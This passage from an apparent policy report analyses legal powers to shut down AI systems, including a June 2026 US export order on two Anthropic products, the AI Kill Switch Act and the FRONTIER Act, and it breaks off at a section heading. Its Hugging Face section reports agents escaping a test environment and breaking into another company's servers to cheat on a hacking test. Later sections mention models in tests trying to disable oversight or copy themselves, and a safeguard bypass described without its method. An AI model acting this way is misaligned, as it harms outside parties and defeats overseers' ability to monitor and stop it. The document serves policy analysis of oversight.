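China's internet regulator can act without a foreign company's cooperation by telling other bodies to take technical measures against a service from outside mainland China. Blocking the service could cut off people in China, but it wouldn't stop the AI or affect copies already downloaded.

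None of these options helps if nobody knows who is running the AI, a problem Hugging Face faced during the July 2026 attack. Korea's emergency power would not have applied unless someone's life or body was at risk. Vietnam's definition of a serious incident does include harm to cybersecurity, but an agency would still have had to identify the developer before ordering it to act. The "affected persons" defined in Vietnam's law would include a company in Hugging Face's position, but the law gives them no role in reporting serious incidents. This is a significant gap, because the victim may be the first to know about an attack.

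### Who coordinates the stop

Korea allows the head of any central agency to request an emergency shutdown of an AI system, but doesn't name a lead agency. Several agencies could therefore act without stopping the whole system. For example, the health ministry might contact a clinic while the science ministry contacts the model's developer. Perez doubts that a power dispersed this way could handle a real emergency. An official who spots the danger can act without waiting for another ministry, but only if that official knows which company controls the part that has to stop.

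Vietnam's law sets out a more structured response to incidents. Companies report incidents through a single national portal, agencies guide the response, and deployers and users must help. But the law doesn't set the order in which the companies should act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

In the scaffolded deployment, the agent program may still carry out purchases it has already queued, even if both model developers cut it off. The safest approach is to revoke the supplier login first, then halt the program and check for unfinished orders. Only the firm is likely to know about all of these parts.

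Vietnam's law leaves the details of each party's responsibilities to government regulations, which could require the company running the agent program to lead the shutdown and report when it is complete. The model developers would then need to act only if that company failed to respond or could not be found.

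## The June 2026 US export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to stop two AI products. It had no national law written for shutting down AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both products from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July.

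The order named Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two models, but they were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic got both products back after repairing the safeguards.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In its launch post, it described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The main difference is in the classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

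Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme. The company also planned a version for biologists that would keep the cybersecurity classifiers and drop the biology and chemistry ones. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

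Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, Fable 5 as sold to customers is a system, because it combines a large model, several classifiers and a connection to another large model. "Fable" and "Mythos" are therefore names for two systems built on the same weights. The separation between model and system isn't perfect, because some of the defences come from training the main model to decline dangerous requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

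### From the order to the return

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

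That requirement did not stop Americans from using either product. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. The last successful reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern, and the next request failed a minute later, about four and a half hours after Anthropic received the letter.

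On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

A third letter lifted the controls on both products on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

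Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report published by techpartner.news. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

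### The government's account and Anthropic's

Both sides trace the order to a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it first.

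The government says it acted reluctantly. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

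According to Anthropic, the government overreacted to a minor finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration the company reviewed had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

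Anthropic has the better evidence about what this bypass exposed, because it named the models it tested and reported what they could do. Kessler attributed the government's assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

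But the government had reason to worry about more than the one bypass. Because the two products share their weights, Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. A gap in them could matter even if the first person to find it got only minor results. In its two statements, Anthropic also did not answer Sacks's claim that the company refused to act. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had given Anthropic a chance to pause or repair the model before the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo).

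### Three readings of what the order controlled

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the government was controlling the model's weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the analysis three days after the order and relied on Anthropic's description of it.

| What the order controls | Whom it reaches | Fit with export law |
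|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents | Good, since the weights are themselves the technology |
| Certain outputs, such as help with cyberattacks | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | Arguable, since "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user, whatever the request | Doubtful, since export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

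A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might need to fix the problem. It would not affect ordinary users, who send requests to a server and never receive the weights.

A control on outputs most closely matches the government's stated fear. If Anthropic's classifiers reliably blocked the dangerous answers, such a control would not require a complete withdrawal, because foreigners could still use Fable 5 for everything else. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to rely on, which was the point the two sides disputed.

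In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found further problems with a ban on access. It wrote that the Commerce Department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

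The department based the letter on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users and is tied to particular countries, yet the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. It also points out that information counts as "technology" only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and that the letter named no such item.

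The letter's central sentence doesn't make clear whether the order covers remote access or only the transfer of model weights. Mayer Brown and Anthropic both read it as covering remote access, although "export" of a model sounds like sending someone the weights. Lutnick's letter of 26 June suggests that remote access is covered. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he wrote that safeguards were in place for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. Those partners use a hosted service, so they would not have needed an exemption from a control on the weights alone.

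That letter also lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for the listed organisations but left Fable 5 restricted. The two share the same weights, so a control on the weights could not have treated them differently. In practice, the department was controlling access to named products. Although the order used the word "model", it regulated something closer to a system or a service.

Naming products in an order can leave its scope unclear. Read literally, "the Mythos or Fable models" could include Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Project Glasswing members already had. Anthropic treated the order as covering only the two new products and said its other models were unaffected. It is also unclear from the quoted words whether the order would have applied if Anthropic had sold the same weights under a third name.

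The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but left the legal questions unresolved. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had the tools to limit a model's spread. The same month, members of Congress proposed a dedicated power in the AI Kill Switch Act.

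### What the withdrawal reached

Anthropic had also made Fable 5 available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions", according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

SB 1047 left it unclear whether a developer "controlled" a copy that a cloud company hosted and sold. In this case, a request from the developer was enough to stop the service. The notice doesn't show whether AWS was contractually required to comply or chose to cooperate with a customer facing criminal penalties. A cloud company that disagreed with the developer might not act so quickly.

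The withdrawal also affected other companies' products. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. Customers had been able to choose the model in several code editors, on the website, in the mobile app and in an agent that runs on GitHub's servers. None of these had to close, because Copilot still offered other Claude models.

According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the American company Legion had been building Fable 5 into products that draft legal documents and manage cases. The order would have allowed Legion's American staff to keep using the model, but it affected them too because Anthropic could not separate them from their Canadian colleagues.

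Older models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, continued to run, even though Anthropic found in tests that these three could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The House members asked Lutnick whether other available models, including open-weight ones, also had the capability that worried him.

### What happened to prompted and scaffolded deployments

If the office-supply firm's prompted assistant had run on Fable 5, the firm would have lost access to the model that evening. Withdrawing a model doesn't delete a customer's system prompt, so the firm could have switched to Opus 4.8 and kept the same prompt, probably with weaker results on long tasks.

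Some products made this change for the user. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions failed while new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8. This can't have happened everywhere, because Willison was calling the model directly from a program and received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

An agent program with no backup model would stop at such an error. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts how one writer lost a software development workflow this way. The scaffolded deployment would have switched to its second model and continued placing orders. The Commerce Department's order was meant to keep a particular set of abilities from foreigners. A customer who moved to a weaker model no longer had those abilities, so the order did not cover, and was not meant to cover, this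 kind of continued operation.

The same substitution would defeat an order meant to stop a dangerous agent. It can be easy, as it was for Copilot customers, who only had to pick another model from a menu. There is less evidence about agents that switch automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check their routing and fallback settings, which suggests that such arrangements are common enough to matter. But none of the accounts of the withdrawal describes an agent that moved to another company's model by itself and kept working. They also don't give figures for how many customers chose Opus 4.8, went to a competitor or waited.

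It is also unclear what happened to tasks already under way, because Anthropic didn't mention them in its statement of 12 June. An abrupt cut-off like this one would fit poorly with the EU's rule that a high-risk system must halt in a safe state.

The episode provides no evidence about the fine-tuned deployment, because Anthropic doesn't publish these models' weights. If it had published them on 9 June, customers would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived.

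### A repair outside the model

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company didn't report any change to the main model, so on 1 July it apparently restored the same weights it had withdrawn on 12 June, with the new classifier added.

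When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests. When it does answer, the classifier has changed which model responds more than what the user can learn. The classifier therefore makes sense mainly as protection against a larger bypass that would expose abilities Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

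The Commerce Department could instead have written a narrower order requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique and leave everything else running. China's Supreme People's Court recommends something similar for unlawful content, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Most Fable 5 sessions never triggered a classifier, so such an order would have spared many customers nearly three weeks of disruption.

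A narrow order also has a drawback, because the known bypass would have stayed open while Anthropic trained the classifier and officials checked it, unless Anthropic found a temporary way to block it. Cutting off the model took one evening and didn't require anyone to agree on how good the safeguards were. That speed mattered a lot if the government was right about the danger.

Officials then faced the harder task of deciding whether Fable 5 was safe enough to return. Examining the weights could not have settled this, because the same weights were acceptable for some users in Mythos 5 but not yet acceptable in Fable 5. Officials had to judge the classifiers and the customers. According to Anthropic, the 12 June letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to learn from talks with officials what it needed to fix.

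## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

The Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic in June because no US law lets an official order an AI shut down. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would allow such orders. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

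### What the bill covers

The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. An AI system is either artificial intelligence itself, as defined in a 2020 federal law, or any software, hardware or tool that "operates autonomously" by using it. The 2020 definition is broad enough to include a trained model, and the second part describes an agent program. Both models and scaffolds can therefore be AI systems, but the bill covers only those developed with enough computing power to exceed the cost threshold.

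At the prices assumed earlier for SB 1047, $100 million buys about 7.2×10^25 operations. That number would rise as computing got cheaper. The open-weight model in the fine-tuned deployment cost $278 million to train at $2 a chip-hour, but the same training would cost less than $100 million if the price fell below 72 cents. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training. H.R. 9917 doesn't specify which date's price to use, so the law could stop covering a model a few years after its release, even if the model hadn't changed.

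The duties fall on a "covered entity", a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one
- it makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year

Companies that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

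The revenue condition works badly for new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition refers to a single model's revenue, Fable 5 could not have made Anthropic a covered entity before 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the test this way, as revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million to train. The sponsors are very unlikely to have meant to leave out every model in its first year, and a court might add up the revenue from all of a company's covered technology, although the wording is singular throughout.

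The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could fix this when it updates the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would consider the burden on small businesses, national security, the technology's capabilities and how companies make the weights available. The thresholds in the bill might therefore last only three months, and Congress would be leaving much of the decision about what to regulate to an agency.

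### What companies would have to be able to stop

CISA would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered entity to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service
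- shut the technology down

The bill doesn't explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. The two may be the same for a model, but shutting down an agent product should also halt the program.

CISA would only have to consider requiring an ability to "throttle" systems too, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a requirement of the bill. Throttling is part of a graduated set of measures that also includes disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The backup measure would matter most to a hospital or a power company, for which a sudden stop could be more dangerous than the fault. CISA's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the rules are due.

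### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered technology down
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
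- concealment, by the technology, of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct. Read literally, the bill would treat it as a loss of control if a covered system adopted the goal of never running out of paper and so kept buying more. The bill's own examples are more serious, such as an AI that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its weights. Any order must also be proportionate to the incident.

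The order could require any of the listed stop capabilities. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Neither SB 1047 nor Vietnam's law requires anyone to check that an AI has stopped.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

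The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue from its technology would owe that entire amount after 25 days. But a violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Arguably, a company whose switch failed during an emergency would owe nothing if it repaired the switch a few weeks later. The exception makes sense for a late report but not for a failed switch.

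### The three test deployments

In the prompted deployment, the developer runs an expensive model and sells access to it. If the developer earns enough, it must be able to stop the model and to suspend the firm's account without affecting other customers. The firm has no duties because it doesn't offer the assistant to anyone else or earn revenue from it.

In the fine-tuned deployment, nobody has a duty to be able to stop the firm's copy. The firm has no such duty for the same reasons as above, and neither does the company that rents out the servers, because it provides computers and doesn't operate the AI.

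In the scaffolded deployment, both model developers may be covered entities, but the firm that wrote the agent program is not.

These results don't depend on whether the computing used to train the original model also counts toward a fine-tuned model or a scaffold, but results in other cases do. Although the firm's fine-tuning used little computing, the weights it produced also depend on the original training. The bill counts the computing used to develop a system without saying how far back to count, whereas SB 1047 listed the derivatives it covered.

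The better reading is that a scaffold's cost doesn't include the cost of training the model it uses. The bill separately mentions companies that operate "a system that incorporates such technology", and those words would add little if every program using an expensive model were itself covered technology. Including training costs would also produce odd totals. For example, an agent that used two models, each costing $60 million to train, might count as a $120 million system even though neither model was covered.

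The case for counting the original model's cost is stronger for a fine-tuned model, because it is a later version of the same weights. If that cost didn't count, the bill would have the same gap as SB 1047 for cheap versions that a developer fine-tunes for its clients.

The revenue test excludes far more companies than the training-cost test. The table shows how the conditions apply to invented companies, each using an AI system that counts as covered technology.

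| Company | Offers the technology to others | Revenue from it last year | Covered entity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to its own model | Yes | $5 billion | Yes |
| Cloud company selling access to a partner's model | Yes | $1 billion | Yes |
| Software company selling an agent built on a hosted model | Yes | $600 million | Probably |
| Start-up selling a similar agent | Yes | $200 million | No |
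| Bank using an agent for its own accounts | No | None | No |

The cloud company would be covered because it operates the model, so the bill avoids SB 1047's uncertainty over whether a developer "controlled" a partner's copy. The $600 million software company is a harder case because it offers customers the use of a model, but only through its own agent. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill as covering model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. She expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, and thinks everyday deployers lack the technical access to build a kill switch.

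That is true of a switch for the model, but not of one for the agent. The start-up can halt its own agent more precisely than the model's developer can, but the bill doesn't require the start-up to keep that ability.

The power to suspend an account partly makes up for this. After a covered incident, the department could order the model's host to cut off the start-up's account, and the agent would lose its model. The suspension would also cut off all the start-up's other customers, including those whose agents were working properly.

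A host might use the "use pattern" wording when a problem spans many accounts. Suppose 300 firms, each with its own account, run copies of a faulty purchasing program that all send almost identical instructions. The host could block requests that match those instructions without first identifying every customer. However, it would need to recognise the pattern in its traffic, and it might also block firms that use similar wording harmlessly.

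Neither method reliably stops the scaffolded deployment, because it can fall back on a second company's model. The bill allows orders only to "the covered entity at issue", which might not include the second company, since a backup model that hadn't yet run would have played no part in the incident. The department also can't send an order to the firm, the only party that can halt the program itself.

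### Downloaded weights and internal models

The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", without SB 1047's limit to models "controlled by a developer". Taken literally, this could include every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and no developer can stop those copies. A court would more likely read "of such covered entity" to mean the copies that the company runs.

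A developer that only publishes weights may not be a covered entity, since a download isn't obviously similar to a hosted service or a programmatic interface. It would also have trouble earning $500 million from weights it gives away for free. The department could change this when it redefines the terms, because it must consider how companies release weights. Lieu's argument for urgency concerned hosted systems. He warned that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

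The bill could require a company to have a kill switch even for models it uses only internally. A company is covered only if it offers its technology to third parties. Once it qualifies because of a model it sells, it must be able to stop "a covered technology" of its own, and those words could include an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million to develop. Under this interpretation, only a laboratory that had never sold anything would not need a switch for its internal models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) instead interprets the bill as excluding all models used only internally.

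### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped an isolated test environment, concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July after the company had contained the attack, left open whether a hosted or an open-weight model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed this on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

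Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the incident as a reason for it. But the text that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the incident probably didn't shape the bill's definitions. That may be why the definitions fit the incident poorly.

The main difficulty is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion has a good purpose, because developers provoke dangerous behaviour to study it and would do so less if each success could bring an emergency order. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, objects that the bill leaves out the scenarios that prompted lawmakers to act.

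The department could answer that the break-in was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. European officials make a similar argument about the EU's research exclusion. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and the agents were still working on their assigned test when they attacked, so a company facing a $20 million daily fine would have a reasonable defence. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

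Without the exclusion, the incident would probably qualify as a loss of control, because the agents got around restrictions and pursued access that nobody had authorised. The research model's internal status would raise a separate problem if courts read the third-party condition narrowly. Even then, an order could still cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model met the cost and revenue tests.

An order would have come too late anyway. Hugging Face had contained the attack by 16 July, and the department couldn't have known where to send an order until 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident once it becomes aware of it, which in this case would have run until 4 August. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and began halting the test runs on 19 July. It didn't act earlier because the people who could have stopped the agents hadn't understood what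 they were doing. A shutdown duty doesn't fix that unless the company also monitors its internal tests.

Stopping the model also wouldn't have undone the intrusion. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers and replace stolen credentials.

The bill probably doesn't address the June export-control episode, although its sponsors said in their statement that it also does that. Amazon's researchers had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model hadn't killed anyone, caused $100 million in damage or pursued a goal of its own, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no covered incident on which to base an order.

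### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that the bill fills a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, in a statement quoted by Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial case, comparing shutdown controls to a car's brakes. He expects developers that can stop their agents to win customers in markets where mistakes are costly.

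Steinhauser is right about the law, although companies can already cut off hosted models, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The duty would matter more if an AI resisted being stopped. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who also supports the bill, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to other servers. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, but the capabilities it requires don't include a switch that still works when the AI interferes with it.

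Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power in time. The July dates support this view, at least for attacks that last a few days. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a continuing danger and refused to act. The government says Anthropic refused in this way in June.

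Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as "a false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. This objection is weaker against a shutdown duty than against a general safety standard, because a company that can switch off its model still has strong reason to prevent accidents that would require a shutdown.

His concern about foreign competitors is harder to assess. The bill doesn't limit covered entities to American companies, and the department could investigate abroad where other law allowed it. But it would have little power over a Chinese company that does no business in the US, and none over open weights on someone's own computers. If the federal shutdown power led customers to avoid American AI, they might switch to systems that no US official can stop. The CyberScoop article predicts this reaction from European governments in particular.

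Thierer's best point is the danger of abuse. A kill switch over an information technology gives the government a way to suppress speech, which he argues raises First Amendment problems. The bill gives him some support, because companies would have to be able to suspend a user whom the Secretary identified as likely to violate their terms of service, which may forbid legal speech. The bill doesn't expressly let the Secretary order that suspension unless a covered incident has occurred, but an official could pressure a company just by naming the user. Removing the reference to terms of service from the Secretary's role would weaken the bill very little.

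A CyberScoop article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access in which researchers soon found a flaw. The worry is that an attacker could take over the switch and turn off AI that banks or power grids depend on. But for hosted models, the bill mostly requires an ability the host already has, and it doesn't connect the government directly to the switch. The comparison would be much closer if CISA demanded remote switches in software that customers run on their own computers.

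Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 does well on the first point, since it names the official, the agencies to consult and the court that reviews the order. It does worse on the other two, because its wording leaves doubt about whether it covers fine-tuned versions, downloaded copies and internal models, and it sets no minimum level of harm for a loss of control.

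### The bill's prospects and the FRONTIER Act

In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. If that fails, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Its chances in the House may then improve, because Democrats will hold the majority there and on 18 November they elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House.

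Its main rival, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also contains a stop power. The House bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, regulates "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence model" from the same 2020 law that H.R. 9917 uses to define part of an "artificial intelligence system", so the choice between "model" and "system" matters less than it seems to.

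Under Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power differs from the one in H.R. 9917 in several ways:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
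| Trigger | An incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Unclear | Expressly included |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | About 45 days if provisional; up to 90 if final, and renewable |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

The time limits and penalty given for the FRONTIER Act come from a PolicyRisk summary, which also lists up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

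The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred, and would apply to a model that a company was only testing. But its threshold of catastrophic risk is much higher, requiring a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Stealing test answers from Hugging Face falls far short of that, so the government would have had to base an order on what the agents might do next.

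The bill also addresses inherited training more directly, by counting the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, the office-supply firm becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning the downloaded model, and the Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop using its copy. On a narrower reading, the count includes only what one developer did to its own models, and the firm's 10^21 operations are far below the threshold.

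The FRONTIER Act has weaker requirements for shutdown capability. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, but the framework need not include a shutdown method.

Congress could combine Lieu's capability duty with Obernolte and Trahan's order power, since the two don't conflict. Their sponsors disagree mostly about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu told Bloomberg Government he would reject a federal standard that states could not exceed. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but she had not yet published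 the text.

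## Experiments on whether shutdown behaviour carries over from a model to what is built on it

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act cite tests in which models tried to disable their overseers' controls. These tests concern compliance, or whether an AI stops when told to. That is different from external stopping, an operator's ability to halt the AI whatever it does in response.

Whoever controls the computers and accounts an AI system runs on can stop it from outside. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its service stopped answering requests to the model, and no customer's prompt could have changed that. Compliance with an instruction to stop depends on the model's behaviour. If an employee types "stop ordering paper" into an office assistant, the model receives the words as more text, and the orders end only if its next output ends them. A prompt, a fine-tune or a scaffold can change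 that output.

A product's design can obscure this difference. A button marked "stop" might end the agent program, or it might only send the model a message asking it to stop. The two properties also overlap when an agent has permission to change the computer it runs on, because it may be able to interfere with the switch. The obvious precaution is to deny the agent access to the switch and the permissions that govern it.

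External stopping is often missing in practice. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the technical means were usually what was missing.

### The maths-problem experiment

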